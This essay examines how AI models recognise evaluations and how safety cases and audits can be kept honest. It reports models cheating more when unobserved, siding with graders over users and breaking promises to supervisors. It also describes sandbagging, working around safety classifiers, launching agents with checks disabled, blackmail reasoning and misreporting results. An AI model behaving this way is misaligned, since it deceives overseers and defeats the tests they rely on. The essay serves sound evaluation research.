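Some problems with model evaluations have no close equivalent among the old bugs. For example, a model can get better at passing a test by training on a copy of it from the internet. Researchers have also known about ImageNet's errors for years, so those errors have survived for a different reason from the ones in OpenBSD or EDK II. Volkov and colleagues report that most people still use the 2012 labels. Scores based on corrected labels couldn't be compared with a decade of published ones, and different teams' corrections conflict.

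Apart from those in ImageNet, the errors lasted much less time than the average software vulnerability, which survived for about four years. This is partly because the benchmarks are young, such as Humanity's Last Exam, which came out only in 2025. Evaluations also have an advantage over old code, because as models rapidly improve, their remaining failures draw attention to questions with wrong answer keys. This helps only with errors that make models fail. When a grader passes bad work, there are no puzzling failures to investigate, and the higher scores look like progress.

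It may also be better to measure a flaw's survival in model releases than in years. Eighteen months is a short time for an operating system, but developers released several generations of models while SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure, and they ran the same faulty tests on each release.

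## What changes when the thing tested can recognise the test?

A model that recognises a safety evaluation can give the answer its developers hope for and then act differently with real users. Recognition matters less for SWE-bench's faulty tests, which would have been just as faulty if no model could tell a benchmark from a real project.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model can pick up this ability in training without anybody intending it, whereas ordinary code can detect a test only if someone programs it to. The fare function returns −1,200 for one rider and two children whether the numbers come from a customer or an auditor. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised emissions tests and reduced the diesel cars' exhaust gases during them.

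### How well can models tell?

According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise evaluations. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which kind each one was. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

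Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

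The older method also made two untested assumptions. Needham and colleagues chose their questions by how well they worked on GPT-4.1 and then put them to every model, which could understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. They also assumed that it didn't matter which model had produced the transcripts of real use. But every model that Li and colleagues tried rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the least test-like, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11 percent of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none.

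These figures show what a model can do when somebody asks. They don't show how often it wonders about this unprompted, or whether it acts on the answer. As a worst case, suppose a model misbehaves at some fixed rate when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a share *h* of tests and a share *f* of real conversations, then

real rate / measured rate = (1 − *f*) / (1 − *h*)

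Suppose also that its suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for tests and real use, with the threshold midway between them:

| AUROC | Tests it suspects | Real conversations it suspects | Real misbehaviour compared with measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 69% | 31% | 2 times |
| 0.89 | 81% | 19% | 4 times |
| 0.95 | 88% | 12% | 7 times |

Running the test more often would not close this gap.

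### Does awareness change behaviour?

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. Developers used to track mainly mentions, by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. Anthropic found significantly more such remarks from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a rate in line with previous models.

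For the next version, Anthropic reported evidence from the model's internal states. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading those states went through each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much those choices changed, or even in which direction. Without that, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the audit's results up or down.

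Experiments can answer this by varying a model's awareness that it is being tested and measuring how its behaviour changes. The simplest way is to add a sentence telling the model about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" before a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

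Researchers can also suppress awareness by steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern in a model's internal activity as it runs. When Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, the model became more cooperative with people who wanted to misuse it, while deception and power-seeking changed little, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card. So the ordinary tests may have made the model look more resistant to misuse than it was. But steering can change more than awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one open model returned empty responses at some strong settings, and a pattern that accompanies tests may also represent some general caution.

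Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned about being evaluated. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it read an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. In one case it reasoned that the puzzle's solution was blackmail.

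Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found a similar split in the open model Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described them as tests of its ability to follow instructions than when it described them as tests of its boundaries. To check whether these descriptions affected compliance, they inserted such sentences into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, and 10 of the 11 sentences shifted compliance in the predicted direction. A developer who reports halving evaluation awareness may therefore have removed only the half that mattered less for safety.

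### How a test wears out

Tests of models can lose value with use, unlike the bus company's two fare tests, which can run every night for ten years without the function learning anything from them. The questions and answers in a model test may enter the training data, as the SWE-bench fixes apparently did. Even if the questions stay secret, published transcripts and papers can show later models what a test looks like.

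Training can also directly raise a model's awareness that it is being tested. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about the set-up of a task over the course of this kind of training, although the training was aimed at capabilities. Training meant to make a model safer can have the same effect. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn says that some alignment training at least doubled o3's evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which remarks about tests rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

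When a model can recognise a test, passing it after a repair is weaker evidence that the flaw is gone. If a programmer corrects the negative fare and the failing test then passes, the flaw is almost certainly gone for that input. If a developer trains a model on a test it failed and it then passes, the training may have removed the bad habit, or it may have taught the model to avoid the habit only when it recognises that the habit would lower its score.

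### Versions of o3 that sided with the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to separate those two outcomes. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike, so the experiment has to make the two come apart:

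1. Generate thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. Generate a second set with the preferences swapped.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they use the first style.

If *R* is the rate at which a copy uses the first style, the result is

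gap = *R*(grader wants it, users don't) − *R*(users want it, grader doesn't)

Højmark and colleagues put the preferences in training documents because a capable model might treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test, which GPT-5.5 did. The main results use log-odds instead of plain rates so that common and rare styles are comparable. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference.

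They first tried the method on models trained towards known goals. They had trained three copies of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified all three correctly. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this error to that copy's weaker training. The method also gave a much larger gap for a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests (86 points, compared with 33 for the original).

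They then applied it to four versions of o3 saved at different stages of one training run. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more, whether it conflicted with the users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise:

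| Promises broken | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that training had made the model more honest. An honesty evaluation can easily produce the results in that column, because a model can often guess that such a test rewards honesty.

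The evidence comes from a single training run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tasks were mostly short, and the rise was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues add that a more capable model might notice the implanted beliefs and hide its preferences, in which case this test would also stop working.

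### Other differences from auditing code

Misleading a user doesn't crash a model the way a memory error often crashes a program. The negative fare didn't crash anything either, but the bus company can rule it out with a one-line check, and nobody has an equally short rule for honesty. In its audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations per model and had another model, Mythos 5, judge the results, so the audit is subject to all the weaknesses of model graders.

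New models also make old test results out of date. Anthropic released version 5 of Fable and Mythos on 9 June 2026, version 5.1 on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November, so a test result from the summer was two versions out of date by winter. Conclusions about how to test models can go out of date as quickly. Four days before the Fable 5.2 result, peralice wrote that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously in a test. Anyone who applied that to Fable 5.2 would have relied on an assumption that had just stopped being true, much as the Ariane 5 engineers did.

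Finally, nobody can review a model the way they would review code. A reader can find the subtraction in the fare function and work out what it does with two children and one rider. Training automatically sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a large model, and no one can work out how the model will behave by reading them line by line. Comparing versions doesn't help much, because further training can slightly change almost all of the weights, while a programmer usually changes only a few lines, which a colleague can read.

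### Can developers work around this?

One response is to build tests from real use. Anthropic starts some of its audits from real internal sessions, but does so sparingly because the audit can become too closely fitted to one situation, and because a new model would not have written what the old one did. To address the second problem, Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of old conversations with the new model's own words, but the original model's style still affected the scores about as much as before.

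Developers can also monitor real use, which removes the need to disguise a test. Through internal monitoring, Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launched other agents with those checks disabled. But ordinary work is a lopsided sample of situations, and may never include the ones that matter most.

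Inspecting internal states can reveal awareness that a model never mentions. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Changing those states is harder. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to print a marker when it sensed a test. Telling the model it was not being evaluated nearly eliminated the marker and worked better than steering its internal states. Telling it that it was deployed did much less, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

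*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes keeping the tests but narrowing the claims based on them. A low rate of misuse in an audit would then support a claim about situations like the audit, and a developer would need more evidence to extend that claim to real users.

Each new model gives people another chance to notice an old error, which is one advantage of replacing models quickly. Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely on most of peralice's tasks that when the grader flagged some cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. It also cheated on a flawed task from an ordinary benchmark, which nobody had built as a trap. An unusually good score can therefore be as useful a warning as a bad one, if somebody reads the transcripts behind it.

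### Which lessons carry over?

The arithmetic of blind tests applies unchanged to AI models, and so does the advice to try a test on a case known to be bad. Højmark and colleagues learned more about their method from the user-pleasing copy it misjudged than they would have from another success.

Developers should still keep their fixed tests, but they also need tests that they don't publish or use in training, and that they replace once exposed. After training away a failure, they should check whether it still occurs in situations that don't resemble the original test.

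Alongside a score, auditors also need to measure how much the model's behaviour changes when it has more or less reason to suspect a test. If the behaviour stays the same, awareness does little harm to the evaluation. By that standard, evidence from one task suggests that Fable 5.1's cheating rate of 57 percent was more trustworthy than Fable 5.2's 34 percent, though it was a worse result.

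## Are safety cases argued afresh or carried over?

A developer with a new model and an old safety case can argue the whole case again, repeat the tests but keep the argument, or rely on the earlier results. Older industries face the same choice when a machine ages or people find new uses for it. The best-known failure involves a British military aircraft.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that followed and published its report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't get to. According to *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed from a valve during in-flight refuelling.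 The design itself was dangerous, since the valve and the pipe were both working as intended.

The Nimrod had a safety case. Haddon-Cave reports that the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Much of the result was wrong:

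| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and put out fires protected the area | The area had no such system |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, for extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
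| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The Nimrods had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 |
| Nothing about overflowing fuel reaching the area | Earlier flights had shown that the valve could release fuel, which ran along the outside and back in |

Anyone who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected several of these entries. But Haddon-Cave (2017) says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the aircraft's home base had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. According to the manual, the full version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

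Haddon-Cave's explanation is that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they thought the safety case was only documenting what they already knew. Those 30 years are evidence of safety, but much of that evidence came from when the aircraft were younger and the air force used them less heavily. From the late 1990s, operations increased in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, while the aircraft got older and harder to maintain.

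The contractor's reports left more than 30 percent of the hazards unclassified and 40 percent open, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Even a reader who knew nothing about aircraft could have seen that the argument was unfinished by counting the open items.

### Does the format invite the mistake?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem goes beyond one bad document. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she reserves the term "safety case" for an argument for why a system is safe. In her slides for *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she objects that a determined author can construct such an argument for any system, including a dangerous one, and that people who set out to prove safety will concentrate on the evidence for it and interpret what they find accordingly.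 This is positive test bias applied to an argument. She concludes that regulators should not certify systems on the basis of such arguments.

However, her slides overstate the Nimrod investigation's findings by claiming that it placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave listed seven factors, beginning with poor design in the 1960s and including the safety case. He called safety cases invaluable when used properly, and recommended keeping them but renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

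Peter Wilkinson, who had helped to regulate oil platforms in Britain and Australia, responded to Leveson's paper in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts her point about confirmation bias and says it is why those countries rely on a strong regulator to challenge each safety case. He adds that fixed rules have a similar weakness, since they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe. Because she gave no source, he also disputes her claim that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates.

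Neither of them could cite good evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Major disasters are rare, and it is hard to separate the effect of safety cases from everything else a regulator or company does. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review which found that Britain's rules had improved the way companies identify hazards, sometimes because a company had never examined its operations so systematically before. That is a benefit of writing a safety case for the first time, and it doesn't show whether companies learn anything from updating one.

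Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases, but they call Leveson's main objection, the risk of confirmation bias, credible. They reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project.

### Defeaters

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) try to build the challenge into the safety case. They ask people writing a safety case to search for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would weaken or overturn a step of the argument if true. A defeater can show that the evidence doesn't support the claim, or it can be evidence that the claim is false. For the fare function, "the tests never included a group without adults" is a defeater of the first kind, and a fare of −1,200 is one of the second.

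The people who write a safety case have to record each defeater and respond to it by showing that it is mistaken, changing the system or the argument so that it no longer applies, or openly accepting it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, an argument that the system is *not* safe. A countercase can succeed with a single strong defeater, as an attacker can with a single vulnerability.

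They also distinguish between being confident in a claim and having evidence for it. Evidence *e* supports a claim *c* only if it would be less likely should the claim be false. One measure of this, due to the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

It is positive if the evidence favours the claim, zero if the evidence makes no difference, and negative if it counts against the claim.

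Suppose a developer is already 90 percent sure that a new model can't do something dangerous, and that a model without the ability would get a low score 95 percent of the time. With invented numbers for a model that does have the ability, a low score gives these results:

| The low score comes from | Chance of a low score if the new model has the ability | Support for the claim | Confidence afterwards |
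|---|---|---|---|
| A good test of the new model | 30% | 0.52 | 97% |
| A test on which the new model may hide its ability | 70% | 0.15 | 92% |
| An old test of an earlier model, unrelated to what has changed | 95% | 0 | 90% |

The final confidence is high in every row. A reader of the third safety case would find a claim, a test result and 90 percent confidence, and might not notice that the test added nothing to that confidence. The Nimrod safety case was much like this one, because the people who wrote it were sure of the conclusion before they collected any evidence.

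Bloomfield and Rushby's own example is close to the third row. To show that a test oracle is sound, an engineer offers extensive checks of it against the previous version of the system. This evidence looks strong only if the requirements are assumed not to have changed. If they have changed slightly, the old checks don't show how the oracle handles the changed requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby give this evidence no value unless the engineer can say more about the changes.

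The numbers are less trustworthy than the questions behind them. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating them, citing Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 ways of quantifying confidence in such arguments and found that all of them could produce implausible results. Recording a defeater is also not enough, because someone must then remove the doubt or accept it as a risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to an earlier safety case about AI and cyberattacks, which included the claim that monitoring would detect all novel attacks within a day. A defeater was recorded against the evidence for that claim, but the safety case did not explain whether anyone would do either.

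### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what the developers intend. They did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro had good goals, which would be much harder. They argued that it lacked the ability to do severe harm even if its goals were bad:

1. To cause severe harm when the company uses it internally, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning usable knowledge of its own circumstances.
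2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in that setting, even if it were misaligned.

If *H* stands for causing severe harm, *S* for stealth and *A* for awareness, the argument has the form

*H* ⇒ (*S* and *A*); not *S* or not *A*; therefore not *H*

This argument is logically valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Phuong and colleagues supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. They based the first premise partly on a comparison with employees, reasoning that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, and that models would get comparable oversight.

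The second premise holds if either ability is missing, so it can still be true if one set of tests is wrong. Suppose each set has an 80 percent chance of being right about its ability. If the two are independent, at least one is right 96 percent of the time. But if the first premise has only a 70 percent chance of being true, the whole argument is sound about 67 percent of the time, and perfect tests would raise that only to 70 percent. Having two sets of tests also helps less than these figures suggest, because a model that recognises tests and underperforms on purpose could mislead both.

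### What six outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people applied Assurance 2.0 to this argument. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing the case and for setting out its structure unusually clearly, then followed Leveson's recommendation to try to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

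The reviewers concentrated on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The safety case's diagram labels the evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither. The closest they found was a short paragraph asserting that oversight had worked in the past, which they considered an intuitive analogy rather than evidence.

They also offered two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, a software installation mistake at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required exceptional stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of the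 usual controls.

How much these examples weaken the argument depends on what counts as severe harm. Phuong and colleagues gave no definition, so the reviewers used their own, which includes losses of more than $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half that, so only the CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample by the reviewers' standard. An earlier Google DeepMind paper described severe harms as ones that "significantly harm humanity", and the company could reasonably reply that a computer outage did not do so.

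It could also reply that both were accidents, whereas the safety case was about deliberate sabotage. This defence is weaker, because if an honest mistake can get past the controls, a deliberate change that looks like one probably can too. The examples show that the premise needed better support than a paragraph of history, though not that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have made such a change.

The reviewers had other doubts about the comparison with employees. Models work faster than people and can produce more output than anyone can review. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Google DeepMind had raised several of these points itself, and about half of the defeaters the reviewers list were already in the original paper. So the company had looked for objections but had not explained why the remaining ones were acceptable.

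The tests stood up to review better, but they had limits. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness depended on one skill, noticing that a task was impossible without editing a configuration file. The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests were informative. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. The tests mostly examined the model alone, whereas in real use memory, tools and other software around the model can supply information it would otherwise have to work out.

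Google DeepMind played a small part in the review. It clarified what it meant by the main claim before the project started, and the reviewers gave it a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers understood from this clarification that the company had deliberately made the claim broad, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the claim depends even more on the premise about oversight.

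The review has two limitations. The reviewers judged the argument by the standards of a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research, which can reasonably leave gaps that would be unacceptable when deciding whether to deploy. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, also helped design Assurance 2.0, so the review was not an independent trial of that method.

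It is also unclear how much the method contributed. The reviewers say that many of their later findings were already visible in the doubts they wrote down after first reading the paper, and that members with more experience of AI and safety engineering noticed more. The group had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, which may have helped, but a few experienced outsiders might have found the gap in the oversight premise in an afternoon without a framework. The reviewers report that formally weighing the evidence was useful as an exercise, but that its outputs were not directly useful.

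### When can an old result stand for a new model?

Phuong and colleagues expected their argument to hold for the near future, including Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months. Their diagram refers to "AI model X in deployment Y", so they could fill in another model's name later. According to Google DeepMind's published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, if a model stays below an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of testing will also stay below the critical level.

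Such a rule can be sensible, because an alert threshold leaves a margin. Suppose *C* is the score at which a capability becomes critical, *A* is the alert threshold, and scores rise by at most *g* points a month. If testers may have underestimated the model by up to *u* points, the result can stand for

*T* = (*C* − *A* − *u*) / *g* months

With a critical score of 60, an alert threshold of 40 and growth of four points a month, a result stays valid for five months if the testers didn't underestimate the model's ability. If growth doubles, or the testers missed ten points of ability, it stays valid for only two and a half months. If they missed more than 20 points, the rule doesn't cover the model they tested. A fixed interval is therefore safe only if somebody keeps checking the rate of growth and the quality of the tests.

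Barrett and colleagues object that the four-month limit is informal and isn't tied to a measurable condition. They also point out that developers are working to add some of the abilities whose absence the argument depends on. The Ariane engineers, by contrast, weren't trying to invalidate the old velocity range. Developers want these abilities because an agent that understands its situation is more useful, and planning and creativity help with ordinary tasks as well as with stealth.

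A finding about one model version may not hold for the next. In peralice's small experiment, test awareness had little effect on cheating by Claude Fable 5.1 but a large effect on cheating by Fable 5.2. Anthropic released the two versions ten weeks apart, so a four-month rule would have let a developer carry the finding about 5.1 over to 5.2.

Other companies have tied new assessments to changes in the model, not only to the calendar. Anthropic's October 2024 scaling policy required a full assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. It defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques also triggered an assessment. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach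 a dangerous capability, if no existing safeguards report addressed the risks. Companies revise these policies often, so later versions may differ.

A trigger based on capability catches a new model that has become stronger, but it can't catch a premise that was false from the start. Applied to the Gemini argument, the difference looks like this:

| Premise | What could make it false for a later model | Would repeating the tests reveal it? |
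|---|---|---|
| The model lacks stealth or awareness | The new model has both | Yes, if the tests are good |
| The tests measure the abilities that matter | The model gains memory or tools, or recognises the tests | Probably not |
| The company supervises models as closely as people | Models write more code than people can review | No |
| People under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm | Nothing new, since it may never have been true | No |

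Repeating the tests on every model would keep the first row up to date while the others grew older. More passes could not raise confidence above the limit set by the premises that nobody rechecks. The CrowdStrike outage happened almost a year before Google DeepMind published its argument, so anyone who checked whether the premise was true could have found that problem without waiting for a new model.

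### Is a safety case finished at release?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that work on safety cases for advanced AI has taken the term from older industries without enough of the practice. Engineers in those industries start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Much of the work on AI instead presents an argument at release. The three authors give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions at every stage, not only because they did well in final tests.

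They want a safety case to cover decisions about training, such as whether to change training to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, and to continue after the model is released. They warn that developers may otherwise end up with "paper safety", a phrase Haddon-Cave also used about the Nimrod. They acknowledge that some of the literature mentions monitoring after release, so their complaint is about emphasis.

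The comparison with engines is limited because engineers can often predict how a design change will affect an engine, while nobody can yet predict a large model's behaviour that well from how a company trained it. Safety cases for AI will therefore have to rely more on tests at release than those for engines do. This makes the period after release more important, because real use may contradict the conclusions drawn from those tests.

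Barrett and colleagues describe how a developer would maintain such an argument. The developer would list the events that require a reassessment, such as an unexpected jump in capability, a new use or a new kind of attack. It would update its list of hazards after near misses and odd behaviour. It would also state when the argument stops applying, in terms of the model version, the setting and the level of capability. The Gemini argument, for example, might stop applying when reviewers can no longer keep up with the code the model writes.

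### The case for keeping an argument stable

Developers need not write every safety case from scratch. The British military's manual requires each organisation that operates an aircraft type to have its own safety case, because each may use the aircraft differently, but it expects the cases to share much of their evidence and argument. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and recommend reuse for general methods. If several safety cases depend on statistical testing, for example, somebody should write down once the conditions under which that method is valid and have them reviewed properly. Each safety case should then show that it meets those conditions. OCB2's designer had a sound theorem of this kind but didn't meet its conditions.

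A stable argument also makes changes easier to see. Suppose a developer claims in one report that its model can't carry out a cyberattack, and in the next report, on a stronger model, that monitoring would stop one. The developer concludes both times that the risk is low, but the second claim needs evidence about the monitoring that the first did not. A reader will see that one claim has replaced the other if both reports follow the same outline, but may notice only that the conclusion hasn't changed if the developer has reorganised everything.

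Returning reviewers are well placed to spot this kind of substitution. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and in March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Barrett and colleagues consider these reviews the closest work to their own and note that they had only limited contact with the developer themselves. More contact can give reviewers access to non-public evidence, such as details of how a company supervises its models, which was the weakest point of the Gemini argument. It may also lead reviewers to accept the developer's framing of the problem, which is a reason to include some people who have never seen the argument before.

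A safety case benefits from a stable outline, but it is dangerous to carry its evidence over unchanged. A developer could keep the same list of claims for years and record beside each one when somebody last checked it and on which model. In the Nimrod's safety case, the entry for the fire suppression system would have had no date because nobody had checked it.

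## Which ways of auditing find what repetition misses?

A list of dates shows which claims nobody has checked, but not which ones are wrong. Auditors also need methods that find errors nobody suspects and, ideally, show how many are left.

### Planting known flaws

Auditors who find nine flaws in a program can't tell whether that is most of them. To find out, a colleague can secretly plant flaws in a copy of the program before the audit. Suppose the colleague plants 20, and the auditors find 12 of them along with nine genuine flaws. They caught 60 percent of the planted flaws. If they caught the same share of the genuine ones, then

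genuine flaws ≈ 9 / (12/20) = 15

and about six remain. Twenty is a small sample, so the real detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent, which puts the total between 11 and 25.

The estimate assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as genuine ones. Planted flaws are usually easier to find, because people plant mistakes they can think of, and hardly anyone would think of the OpenBSD flaw. If the auditors find genuine flaws only half as often as planted ones, there are 30 genuine flaws and 21 are still undiscovered.

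Mutation testing plants bugs automatically, but it can be slow. If the tests take ten minutes, running them on 1,000 altered copies of the program takes about a week of computing. Some changes also don't affect what the program does, so no test can catch them.

Regehr and Livinskii describe a way around this second problem in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*. They wanted to know whether Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler has preserved a function's behaviour, ever misses a real difference. The compiler makes too few mistakes to supply test cases, so they generated random functions, altered each one slightly, ran both versions, and kept only the pairs that gave different results.

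Flaws that a check has already missed are good ones to plant, because nobody had to imagine them. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) recommends treating any bug that escapes a fuzzer as a bug in the fuzzer first, and improving the fuzzer until it can find that bug and related ones before repairing the program. When matklad tried this on a text-search library, the new fuzzer found a different bug before it found the intended one. matklad calls this weak evidence, since it is easier to find a bug you already know about.

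Airports routinely use software to add pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners learn afterwards which threats were artificial, and the software records how many they caught. Screeners also see threats more often this way, which should reduce the misses that rarity causes. Code reviewers could use the same method, but they would have to agree to it and make sure no planted flaw reached users. In 2021 Linux maintainers banned contributions from the University of Minnesota because researchers there had sent them deliberately flawed changes without warning.

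### Auditing games with AI models

Researchers test people who audit AI models by planting a bad habit in a model rather than a mistake in code. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the systems that score models during training. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that three teams succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. The extra access probably mattered, but because only one team lacked it, the test can't establish how much.

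The teams had only one model to examine, and it was flawed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the game harder by including models that didn't sandbag. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged and some of which only had odd habits. A second team of three or four people had 160 hours of working time to tell them apart, then another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. They misclassified most of the models in both phases and raised several false alarms. Their most useful technique was to train a model briefly on correct answers, but this sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too. One team auditing so few models is not enough to establish a general success rate.

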